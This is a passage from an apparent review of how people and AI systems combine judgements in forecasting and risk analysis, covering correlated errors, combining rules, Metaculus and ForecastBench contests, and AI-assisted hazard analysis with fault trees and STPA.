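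Many papers on human-AI teams assume that human and AI errors are independent given the true answer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes this assumption for easy cases, where human errors are mostly random, but acknowledges that the assumption fails if people and models share systematic weaknesses.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 questions about overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people. People got 62.5 per cent right and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3 per cent. Only the people were right on 12.7 per cent of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78 per cent. People's errors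 were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than the two tested models' errors were with each other (0.60), which makes a person a more useful partner for either model than the other model would be.

Shi and colleagues could not reliably realise this potential. They tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers in 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers alone. The rules relied on confidence, which only moderately predicted who was right.

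Showing people the AI's suggestions seemed to reduce their potential to correct its errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups without help were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for groups who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. A comparison with Google's Gemini, using a different form of help, showed a similar fall. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the fall. If it did, measuring error correlation before people see the AI's answers overstates what they can add afterwards.

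### A guaranteed gain from an AI of uncertain quality

Analysts often have to use an AI before they know how good it is at the task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when such an analyst can be sure of benefiting. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate a quantity, such as the power a region would lose in a storm, and the analyst combines the two estimates. The analyst wants the combination to have a lower mean squared error than the person's estimate alone, at every level of AI quality the analyst considers possible.

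Such a combination, with positive weight on the AI's estimate, exists exactly when

γ < δ · Var(φH|θ) / Var(φH)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The true value, which varies from case to case | variance 1 |
| φH | The person's estimate, scaled so that it is the best guess of θ from the person's information | |
| Var(φH) | How much the person's estimates vary over all cases | 0.6 |
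| Var(φH\|θ) | How much they vary among cases with the same true value, which is pure noise | 0.24 |
| δ | The lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the analyst considers possible | 0.5 |
| γ | The highest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the analyst considers possible | 0.1 |

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.2. The shared error γ is 0.1, which is below this limit, so a small gain is guaranteed. If the AI's estimates have a variance of 1, the mean squared error falls by at least (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, from 0.40 to 0.39. If γ were 0.3, any positive weight on the AI could raise the error. If γ were −0.1, so that the AI tended to be too high where the person was too low, the guaranteed error would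 fall to 0.31.

The limit on shared error is stricter for better analysts because their estimates contain less noise for the AI to correct. If Var(φH) is 0.9 in the same example, noise makes up a tenth of it, and the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

This condition guarantees only that the pair beats the person. This is synergy when the person is the stronger partner, as in the example, but a pair with a stronger AI could meet the condition and still do worse than the AI alone. The difficulty comes entirely from uncertainty about how the two estimates relate to the truth. An analyst who knew this exactly could gain from any information the AI added.

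Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on two sets of predictions. When people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 survey experiments, the correlation was 0.216. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the correlation between human experts' errors and GPT-5's was 0.963.

The ForecastBench figure of 0.963 is weak evidence of how often good forecasters and good models err together, because the underlying results suggest a problem with the questions or the scoring. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to every question. Asking GPT-5 for an unreasonable forecast cut its error to 0.216.

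The researchers also tried to make the models err differently from people, for example by telling them to predict and correct human errors or to avoid an earlier line of reasoning. The correlation between the models' errors and people's turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when GPT-5-mini was asked to make an "unreasonable prediction" about the survey experiments, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The correlation fell to −0.338. The model's own predictions became less accurate but more useful in combination with the human ones, cutting the error by about 6 per cent compared with the best use of the human predictions alone.

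Weights learned on one topic may not suit another. For experiments on immigration attitudes, Byun and Wilder tried weighting people and AI with weights learned on other survey topics. The error was about six times as large as with weights learned on immigration attitudes. On several other topics, transferring the weights did no harm. An analyst who wanted to apply weights from ordinary power cuts to continental blackouts could not know in advance whether the transfer would increase the error.

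### Why confidence does not show whom to believe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that rules such as following whoever is more confident, or averaging the two probabilities, are not a safe way to settle disagreements between a person and an AI. This holds even if both are perfectly calibrated, so that events to which either gives a probability of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. The proof concerns fixed rules that turn the two probabilities into a yes or a no.

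An example with 100 cases shows what can go wrong:

- In 40 cases, the person and the AI both say 80 per cent, and the event always happens.
- In another 40, both say 40 per cent, and the event happens in 20.
- In the last 20, one says 80 per cent and the other says 40, half of them each way round, and the event never happens.

Both partners are calibrated. Of the 50 events that each rates at 80 per cent, 40 happen, and of the 50 that each rates at 40 per cent, 20 happen. Each partner answers "yes" above 50 per cent and "no" below it, and gets 70 cases right alone. When they disagree, averaging their probabilities gives 60 per cent and following the more confident partner gives 80 per cent, so both rules produce a "yes". None of the events in the 20 disagreements happens, so each rule gets only 60 cases right, fewer than either partner alone.

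Peng and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind does worse than the less accurate partner in some situation, unless it always follows the same partner except when the other is completely certain, with a calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1. One partner could therefore make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious errors. An AI could do the overruling when it finds an arithmetic mistake in an engineer's load calculation, but nobody can be certain in this sense about whether there will be a blackout next year.

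The theorem rules out a guarantee, but many pairs will do well without one. It also covers only rules that use just the two probabilities, while a person can look at the case itself and notice, for example, that the AI has used an outdated map of the grid. Peng and colleagues explain that other methods of combining judgements work because they have either independent errors or data on how the partners' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. In the example, anyone who had seen the outcomes of a few dozen disagreements would learn to answer "no" whenever the partners differ, and would score 80. Analysts of rare disasters have no such record, and they cannot assume that their errors are independent of those of an AI that has learned from the same accident reports.

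### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence, an error that economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this error can matter, using the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If one flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their judgements are independent, it is 83.1 per cent.

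The second flag adds much less evidence if the AI and the doctor read the same ambiguous shadow on the same scan. If the AI repeated half of the doctor's false alarms, while their correct detections remained independent, the chance that two flags were right would be about 9 per cent. A doctor who assumed independence would still put it at 83 per cent. Similarly, if an engineer and an AI both flag a rare accident sequence after reading the same incident report, they could be making the same mistake.

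Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model in which a person and an AI estimate a quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

Here τ0, τH and τA are the amounts of information in background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues. The first term is the error the person would have if the clues were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table sets τ0 and τH to 1 and λ to 0.6, so the person already has 60 per cent of the AI's clues.

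| AI's information (τA) | Person alone | AI alone | Pair, ignoring overlap | Pair, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

Lower numbers are better. A person who correctly allows for the overlap does better than either partner alone in every row. A person who ignores it does worse with the weak AI than without it, achieves synergy with the middle AI, and does worse with the strong AI than that AI does alone. In this model, any AI helps this person if less than half of its clues overlap with theirs. Above half, a weak AI makes their results worse, and with these values for τ0 and τH, synergy is impossible once the overlap reaches 75 per cent.

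Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong AI will always do better alone than with a person who neglects overlap. This follows only if people never learn to account for the overlap. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are and misjudge only the overlap, but an analyst of a new kind of disaster is likely to be unsure of all three.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on yes-or-no decisions by members of the same team, adds a second fault to the model, which is that people give the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Correcting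 this would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

Distrust can partly offset double counting, because a person who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence they would have counted twice. Training people to trust an AI more could therefore make them less accurate where the overlap is high. The overlap in these data was too small to show how far people neglected it, so the data do not test that prediction well. Kong and colleagues also place GPT-4o in the range where the AI alone beats the pair, whereas Riedl and Weidmann found synergy between people and the same model on similar questions. Whether the pair beats the AI may depend on how researchers score the AI alone.

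### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these results rely on ground truth, meaning an independently established correct answer. Checking the correction conditions takes many cases with such answers, and the Iberian blackout supplied only one. Analyst A overruled the AI 120 times and was right 70 times. If such decisions were no better than coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Even 1,000 scored cases would therefore not be enough to show, by the usual 5 per cent standard, that analyst A adds anything to the AI.

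Agreement is easier to observe, since an analyst can ask an AI about thousands of imagined failures and count how often its answers match their own. But the two may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and the analyst can only find out which by observing outcomes. Byun and Wilder account for this in their model by treating the overall link between the two estimates as known and the AI's link to the truth as unknown. They still assume that analysts know their own accuracy, but people who have never seen the event they are estimating do not know how accurate they are.

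Much of risk analysis also lacks the yes-or-no form that the correction conditions and the no-free-lunch theorem require. If neither the engineer nor the AI thinks of a way the grid could fail, they have nothing to disagree about. The omission belongs with the 50 cases in which both were wrong, and a rule that follows both whenever they agree can never correct it. Some orthopaedists did correct shared wrong answers on the X-rays, but they had an image to look at again.

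Analysts can create substitutes for ground truth by planting known faults in a simulated grid or by replaying an old accident with the ending removed. These tests can show whether a pair meets the correction conditions on the planted faults. How well the result applies to a real grid depends on how closely the simulation matches it, and an AI may already have read about the old accident. Shi and colleagues faced a milder shortage of ground truth. They reviewed more than forty sets of questions and kept eight, partly because they needed answers that were at least 90 per cent reliable. Their estimate of how many mistakes people and AI share therefore comes from questions with unusually dependable answers. Forecasts of elections or prices can also be checked against the outcome, usually within months.

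## Does AI help people forecast uncertain events?

Forecasting is the best-measured part of risk analysis because people's probabilities can be scored once the outcome is known. For example, a forecast of whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026 can be scored on that date.

Testing AI on future events also prevents leaked answers, which spoil many tests of AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways answers can leak when researchers test a model on past events. The model's training text may include the outcome, or the material it consults may contain information from after the event.

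Under the usual scoring rules, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen (0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1²).

### The overconfident assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran an early test of whether a language model helps people forecast. On 21 November 2023 they asked paid online participants (991 after exclusions) to predict six numbers for the end of December. These included the dollar's value in roubles, the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network.

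Each participant had to consult a randomly assigned chatbot at least once. The main chatbot ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The instructions were to start from the base rate (how often similar events had happened before) and adjust for the case at hand. Another group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

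People who used the superforecasting assistant had an average error 24 per cent lower than the control group's. The error was 28 per cent lower with the overconfident assistant, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be chance. The overconfident assistant's result was unexpected, because it was a much worse forecaster by itself. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the superforecasting assistant.

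Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. Answers to the Bitcoin question suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. Many participants seem to have entered something like the price of one bitcoin instead of the network's computing power, which is a far larger number. Users of the overconfident assistant were at most half as likely to make this mistake. Even a badly biased forecast can help someone who does not know roughly how large the answer should be.

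Without the Bitcoin question, the gains were 41 per cent for the superforecasting assistant and 29 per cent for the overconfident one, which is the expected order. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. On the rouble question, users of the overconfident assistant did worse than the control group.

The overconfident assistant's effect on groups is more worrying. The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because their errors partly cancel out. On the five questions other than Bitcoin, the median forecast had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate on average but made their median forecast much worse, presumably because it pushed many of them in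 the same direction. With the Bitcoin question included, however, that assistant's group had the best median forecast, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

The experiment gave every group a chatbot and did not test the AI alone. It therefore shows that a strong model that gives forecasts is more useful than a weak one that doesn't. It does not prove that AI helps people forecast better than they would unaided, and it cannot test whether people and AI together forecast better than either alone. Schoenegger and colleagues also warned that any benefit from keeping a person involved might be temporary. They said that people improved on chess machines' play for about ten years, until 2004, after which the machines became much stronger than people.

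### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has run regular contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selected the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that no bot was chosen because of lucky forecasts on the shared ones. It then combined the ten bots' forecasts, and separately combined the professionals' forecasts.

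On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60 per cent and the professionals 73 per cent, the score is −19.6, close to the bots' average in the second quarter of 2025. Their average in summer 2026 corresponds to 60 per cent against 60.2.

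| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The professionals were ahead every time, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large in about 94 per cent of such contests.

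In spring 2026 the professionals scored better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot that season, and four of the ten did so in summer. Teams of two to ten bots came closer to the professionals in spring, scoring around −2 against them, while the best single bot scored −4.51.

Bigger teams of bots did worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer 2026, partly because a large team includes many weak forecasters. Averaging also cannot remove errors that the bots share, a risk that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines.

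AI systems have also risen in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup and that bots held five of the top ten places in August, partway through the summer Cup. AI systems took the top two places when the summer Cup ended in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI had won.

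De Neufville, who works with a company that enters a bot, compares these contests to exhibition matches. Participants choose how many questions to answer, so a rank can be misleading. One of Metaculus's own bots placed in the top 3 per cent of the spring Cup, coming 33rd against 1,130 people. But according to Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also came 33rd among the 54 participants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

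### Parity, or a copy of the market price?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about a different test. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data series such as share prices. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first overall among AI systems, and on market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

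The Institute could not rule out that this system was as accurate as its superforecasters (p = 0.41), or that those from xAI and Google DeepMind were (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. The most important of the Institute's several caveats is that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024. Comparing them with today's systems requires a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, an adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

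Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later that month, objects to how the human forecasts in the comparison were made. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism has merit. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in, and trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals.

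Good Judgment also asks whether the top systems are forecasting at all or only repackaging prediction market prices. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. ForecastBench gave participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

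In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how accurate forecasters could be by copying market prices. Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough results to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

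The Institute converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and answering 50 per cent to everything earns 50 points. On that scale, Dominus compares copying with the actual results from August 2026:

| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
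| Copying the newer price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying could therefore explain most of a basic model's success, but copying alone would not match the score of Cassi's system. Dominus also points out that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree. The Metaculus contests also somewhat support the parity claim, because their bots could not see the professionals' answers.

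Other tests have found that a market with many traders is hard to beat. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error. Earlier research had found such groups as accurate as a human crowd, but that crowd consisted of non-experts who each made a forecast at one point in time, whereas traders keep reacting to news and to one another.

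### What people still add

Simple averaging gives the clearest gain from combining human and machine forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the market price on questions from busy prediction markets, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. Combining the two gave a more accurate forecast than either alone. Bots also trade in these markets, so the price is not a purely human forecast, but the result shows that a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one if it contains different information.

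Combining human and AI forecasts can also fail to help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well people and models could predict which technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They compared 30 projects, two at a time, while fundraising was still under way. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79 per cent of the pairs correctly. The best human, among 346 managers and three trained investors, ranked about 60 per cent correctly. No combination of human and AI forecasts was more accurate than the best model alone.

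Comparison with the best model is a demanding test, because nobody could know which model was best until the results were in. Still, the human judges were so much less accurate that they had little to contribute. There were also few projects, and the managers had experience evaluating business options but no record as skilled forecasters.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, by Ming (2026), reports a pilot experiment on how people use AI, in which 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and each of the other 14 could use one of four language models. Every team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket on economics, business and international relations, and each member then entered a separate forecast.

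Ming observed how the people with AI worked and grouped them by style. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, "validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
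| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The cyborgs had a lower average error than any of the four models alone, and came close to the market. But the average error for everyone with access to AI was about 13.5, only slightly better than for people without it and much worse than for the models. Most people in this experiment would have done better by submitting the model's forecast unchanged. Even the automators had almost twice the models' average error, which is hard to explain if they were mostly copying the models' forecasts.

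Ming did not assign the styles at random, so we cannot conclude from the table that the cyborg style causes better forecasts. The cyborgs scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to see other points of view, and somewhat higher on reasoning tests. Among people without AI, those who scored higher on each of these measures also tended to forecast more accurately. The nine cyborgs might therefore have forecast best however they used the model. The validators also numbered only nine, and their scores varied widely.

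A smaller side experiment tried to change how people used AI by giving thirty other people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Thirty per cent of them became cyborgs, compared with 21 per cent in the main experiment, a difference of a few people. Those who would otherwise have copied the model's answers were only as accurate as people without AI, and nearly everyone disliked the model.

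*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which people and simple trading programs jointly forecast whether a published study's result would hold up when other researchers repeated it. The programs, trained on 402 earlier replication attempts, bought and sold contracts based on 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. People with a background in the field read the paper and traded alongside the programs for about 12 hours, each with $25 per study. Every purchase moved the price, and the final price served as the joint forecast.

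Markets that mixed people and programs matched or beat markets with only programs in most of the six fields, but not in marketing or education. With five studies per field, one surprising result could reverse the finding for that field. The programs were also much simpler than current language models, which could have read the papers themselves.

How much room people have to improve on a better AI depends partly on how accurate they are. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Suppose that each person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and all errors are independent. The final answer is right with probability

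*ha* + *h*[*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The rest covers disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, the rule is right 80.5 per cent of the time, more often than either alone. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the rule is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, so the AI should work alone. The rule beats the AI only while *a* is below *h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), which is about 84 per cent when people are right 70 per cent of the time.

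People and models that read the same news will make some of the same errors, as Byun and Wilder found on ForecastBench, and these shared errors shrink this margin. The rule was tested on six datasets, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts as well as medical and other data, and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three people. This result shows an improvement over people, but not that a better AI still needs their input.

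People may contribute most by recognising when everyone else is wrong. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters put the chance of a US interest rate cut in September 2025 at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that the Financial Times tested was at times below 90. The cut happened, but forecasting 100 rather than 92 per cent improved the Brier score by only 0.006, and would have led to the worst possible score if there had been no cut. One correct forecast is not enough to show whether the superforecasters' confidence reflected skill.

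Some of the human work in forecasting has shifted to building bots that forecast. *Programming Prescience* (2026) argues that designing and evaluating these bots could become an important human task in its own right, quite different from ordinary forecasting. In spring 2026, none of the simple bots that Metaculus runs, which pair a standard prompt with a news search, reached the top ten. The winner combined several research tools and models and averaged repeated forecasts. Its designers took no part in the individual forecasts.

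### From next quarter to the next catastrophe

These contests measure a narrow part of risk analysis. The spring 2026 questions on Metaculus all had answers by the end of May. Half of the market questions on ForecastBench had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders already considered those outcomes nearly settled. Good Judgment complains that its clients ask about emerging risks with little data, unlike questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

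Forecasts of rare events also take a long time to score. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a national blackout at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. After 20 years without a blackout, the record would favour the lower estimate by only 1.5 to 1 (0.99²⁰ / 0.97²⁰). Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 147 years without a blackout. The difference matters now, though, because the higher estimate could justify spending three times as much on prevention. Pooling data from many countries would produce evidence faster, but only if their grids are similar and do not fail together.

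Analysts can get quicker feedback by forecasting the steps that lead to a disaster, such as how often voltage will exceed its limits next month. A forecaster who does well on such questions deserves more trust than one who does badly. But good estimates of each step do not show how the steps would interact in a crisis.

Forecasts can also change what happens. If an AI forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a blackout and the operators prevent it by switching on more equipment, the forecast scores worse than a forecast of zero would have. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the field's unsolved problems. It hardly affects forecasting contests about football or share prices, but it matters for risk analysis, whose main purpose is to prevent the predicted event.

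De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, because they need to know why something might happen and what would make it less likely, and to compare many alternatives. AI could help a lot with this, since de Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. But no tournament scores the explanations, and a forecast can give an accurate probability while getting the causes wrong.

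Tournament organisers also choose the questions that forecasters answer. Before April 2025, organisers of a contest about European power cuts would probably not have included a question about a grid collapse caused by excess voltage, because Europe had no such case on record, and good scores on the other questions would not have revealed the omission.

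## Can AI find hazards that human analysts miss?

A hazard has to be identified before anyone can forecast it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modelling into building scenarios that trace how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how serious each scenario is. Language models can list scenarios in minutes, and some of their lists contain hazards that experts had overlooked. These lists also contain many errors and repeats, and models are less reliable at judging which hazards matter.

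### How a shared cause breaks a fault tree

In a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, analysts connect the failures with gates. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose a hospital has two diesel generators in case the grid fails, which happens in one year out of ten. A generator fails if its engine does not start or if it has no usable fuel. The hospital loses power if the grid and both generators fail. The table gives the probabilities when each generator has its own fuel tank and when they share one.

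| Event | Separate tanks | Shared tank |
|---|---|---|
| An engine does not start | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A tank has no usable fuel | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One generator fails (OR) | 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.0494 | 0.0494 |
| Both generators fail (AND) | 0.0494² = 0.0024 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² = 0.0209 |
| The hospital loses power in a given year (AND) | 0.1 × 0.0024 = 0.00024 | 0.1 × 0.0209 = 0.0021 |

The hospital can expect to lose power about once in 4,100 years if its two generators have separate fuel tanks, but about once in 480 years if they share one, even though no part is less reliable. With a shared tank, analysts can't simply multiply the two generators' failure probabilities, because bad fuel stops both at once.

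A grid failure can also make backup power more likely to fail. The Iberian blackout, for example, hampered deliveries of diesel to hospitals. If a blackout raised the chance of a hospital having no fuel to 20 per cent, the hospital would lose power about once in 50 years.

The arithmetic is easy once someone has noticed the shared tank. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional methods depend on the team's experience and mostly guide analysts through scenarios they already know or have imagined.

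A Bayesian network handles shared causes more flexibly. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The tank would appear once, with an arrow to each generator. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, which is more than most experts would have the patience to estimate. A language model could fill in the table quickly, but the network's accuracy would depend on the model's estimates.

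### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback as well as broken parts. Applied to a power grid, the method has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A blackout is a loss, and excess voltage is a hazard.
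2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. Grid operators switch reactors on and off and see voltage readings, while relays disconnect power plants automatically.
3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, and write a rule to prevent it.

The third step uses a checklist of four kinds of unsafe action, which *STPA LLM Smoke Detector* takes from the STPA handbook. The examples here are for connecting a shunt reactor, which lowers the voltage.

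| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The voltage is rising and the operator leaves the reactor off |
| Taken when harmful | The operator connects the reactor when the voltage is already low |
| Taken too early, too late or out of order | The operator connects the reactor after plants have begun to disconnect |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator disconnects the reactor during a brief dip, and the voltage then climbs |

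In the fourth step, an analyst might notice that operators switch the reactors by hand, even though voltage can run out of control within seconds. A rule could then require automatic switching. A search for broken parts could miss this hazard, because the reactor, the operator and the voltage meter might all be working normally.

STPA takes a lot of repetitive work. Five controllers with ten actions each give 200 cases to examine in the third step alone. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and kind of unsafe action. A language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. In tests with models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

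This prevents the model from skipping cases, but only for actions in the control structure, which the model also drew. If it left out small solar plants, for example, no blank entry would prompt it to consider them. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that such tools may cite safety standards that do not exist, or write rules too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

### Learning from incident reports

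Analysts also look for hazards in reports of past incidents. Mascia and colleagues built a system that uses NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others send voluntary, confidential reports. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as an emergency landing. The system then proposes factors that could combine to cause it, describes how they might do so, and shows the most similar real reports.

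One version of the system starts from combinations with a high plausibility score, which depends on how many of the factors, alone and in groups, have already occurred with that outcome. Suppose it proposes icing, a failed flight computer and a misunderstanding in the crew. If all three have occurred singly with that outcome, and two of the three pairs have, but never all three together, the score is

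3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1 = 1.67

out of a maximum of 3. This is not a probability, because a pair that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times.

Mascia and colleagues tested realism by comparing each scenario with the closest real report that the system had not seen. Both measures favour scenarios that resemble past incidents. The researchers use "novel" to mean a new combination of known factors, not an unknown kind of failure. A similar system for European power grids would probably have given a low score to a collapse caused by excess voltage before the first one happened in 2025. The aviation reports also come from people who survived the incidents they describe.

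### AI's lists compared with experts' lists

Few studies compare hazard lists made by AI with lists made by experts, and most cover a single system. Hardly any of them test experts alone, AI alone, and both together on the same task.

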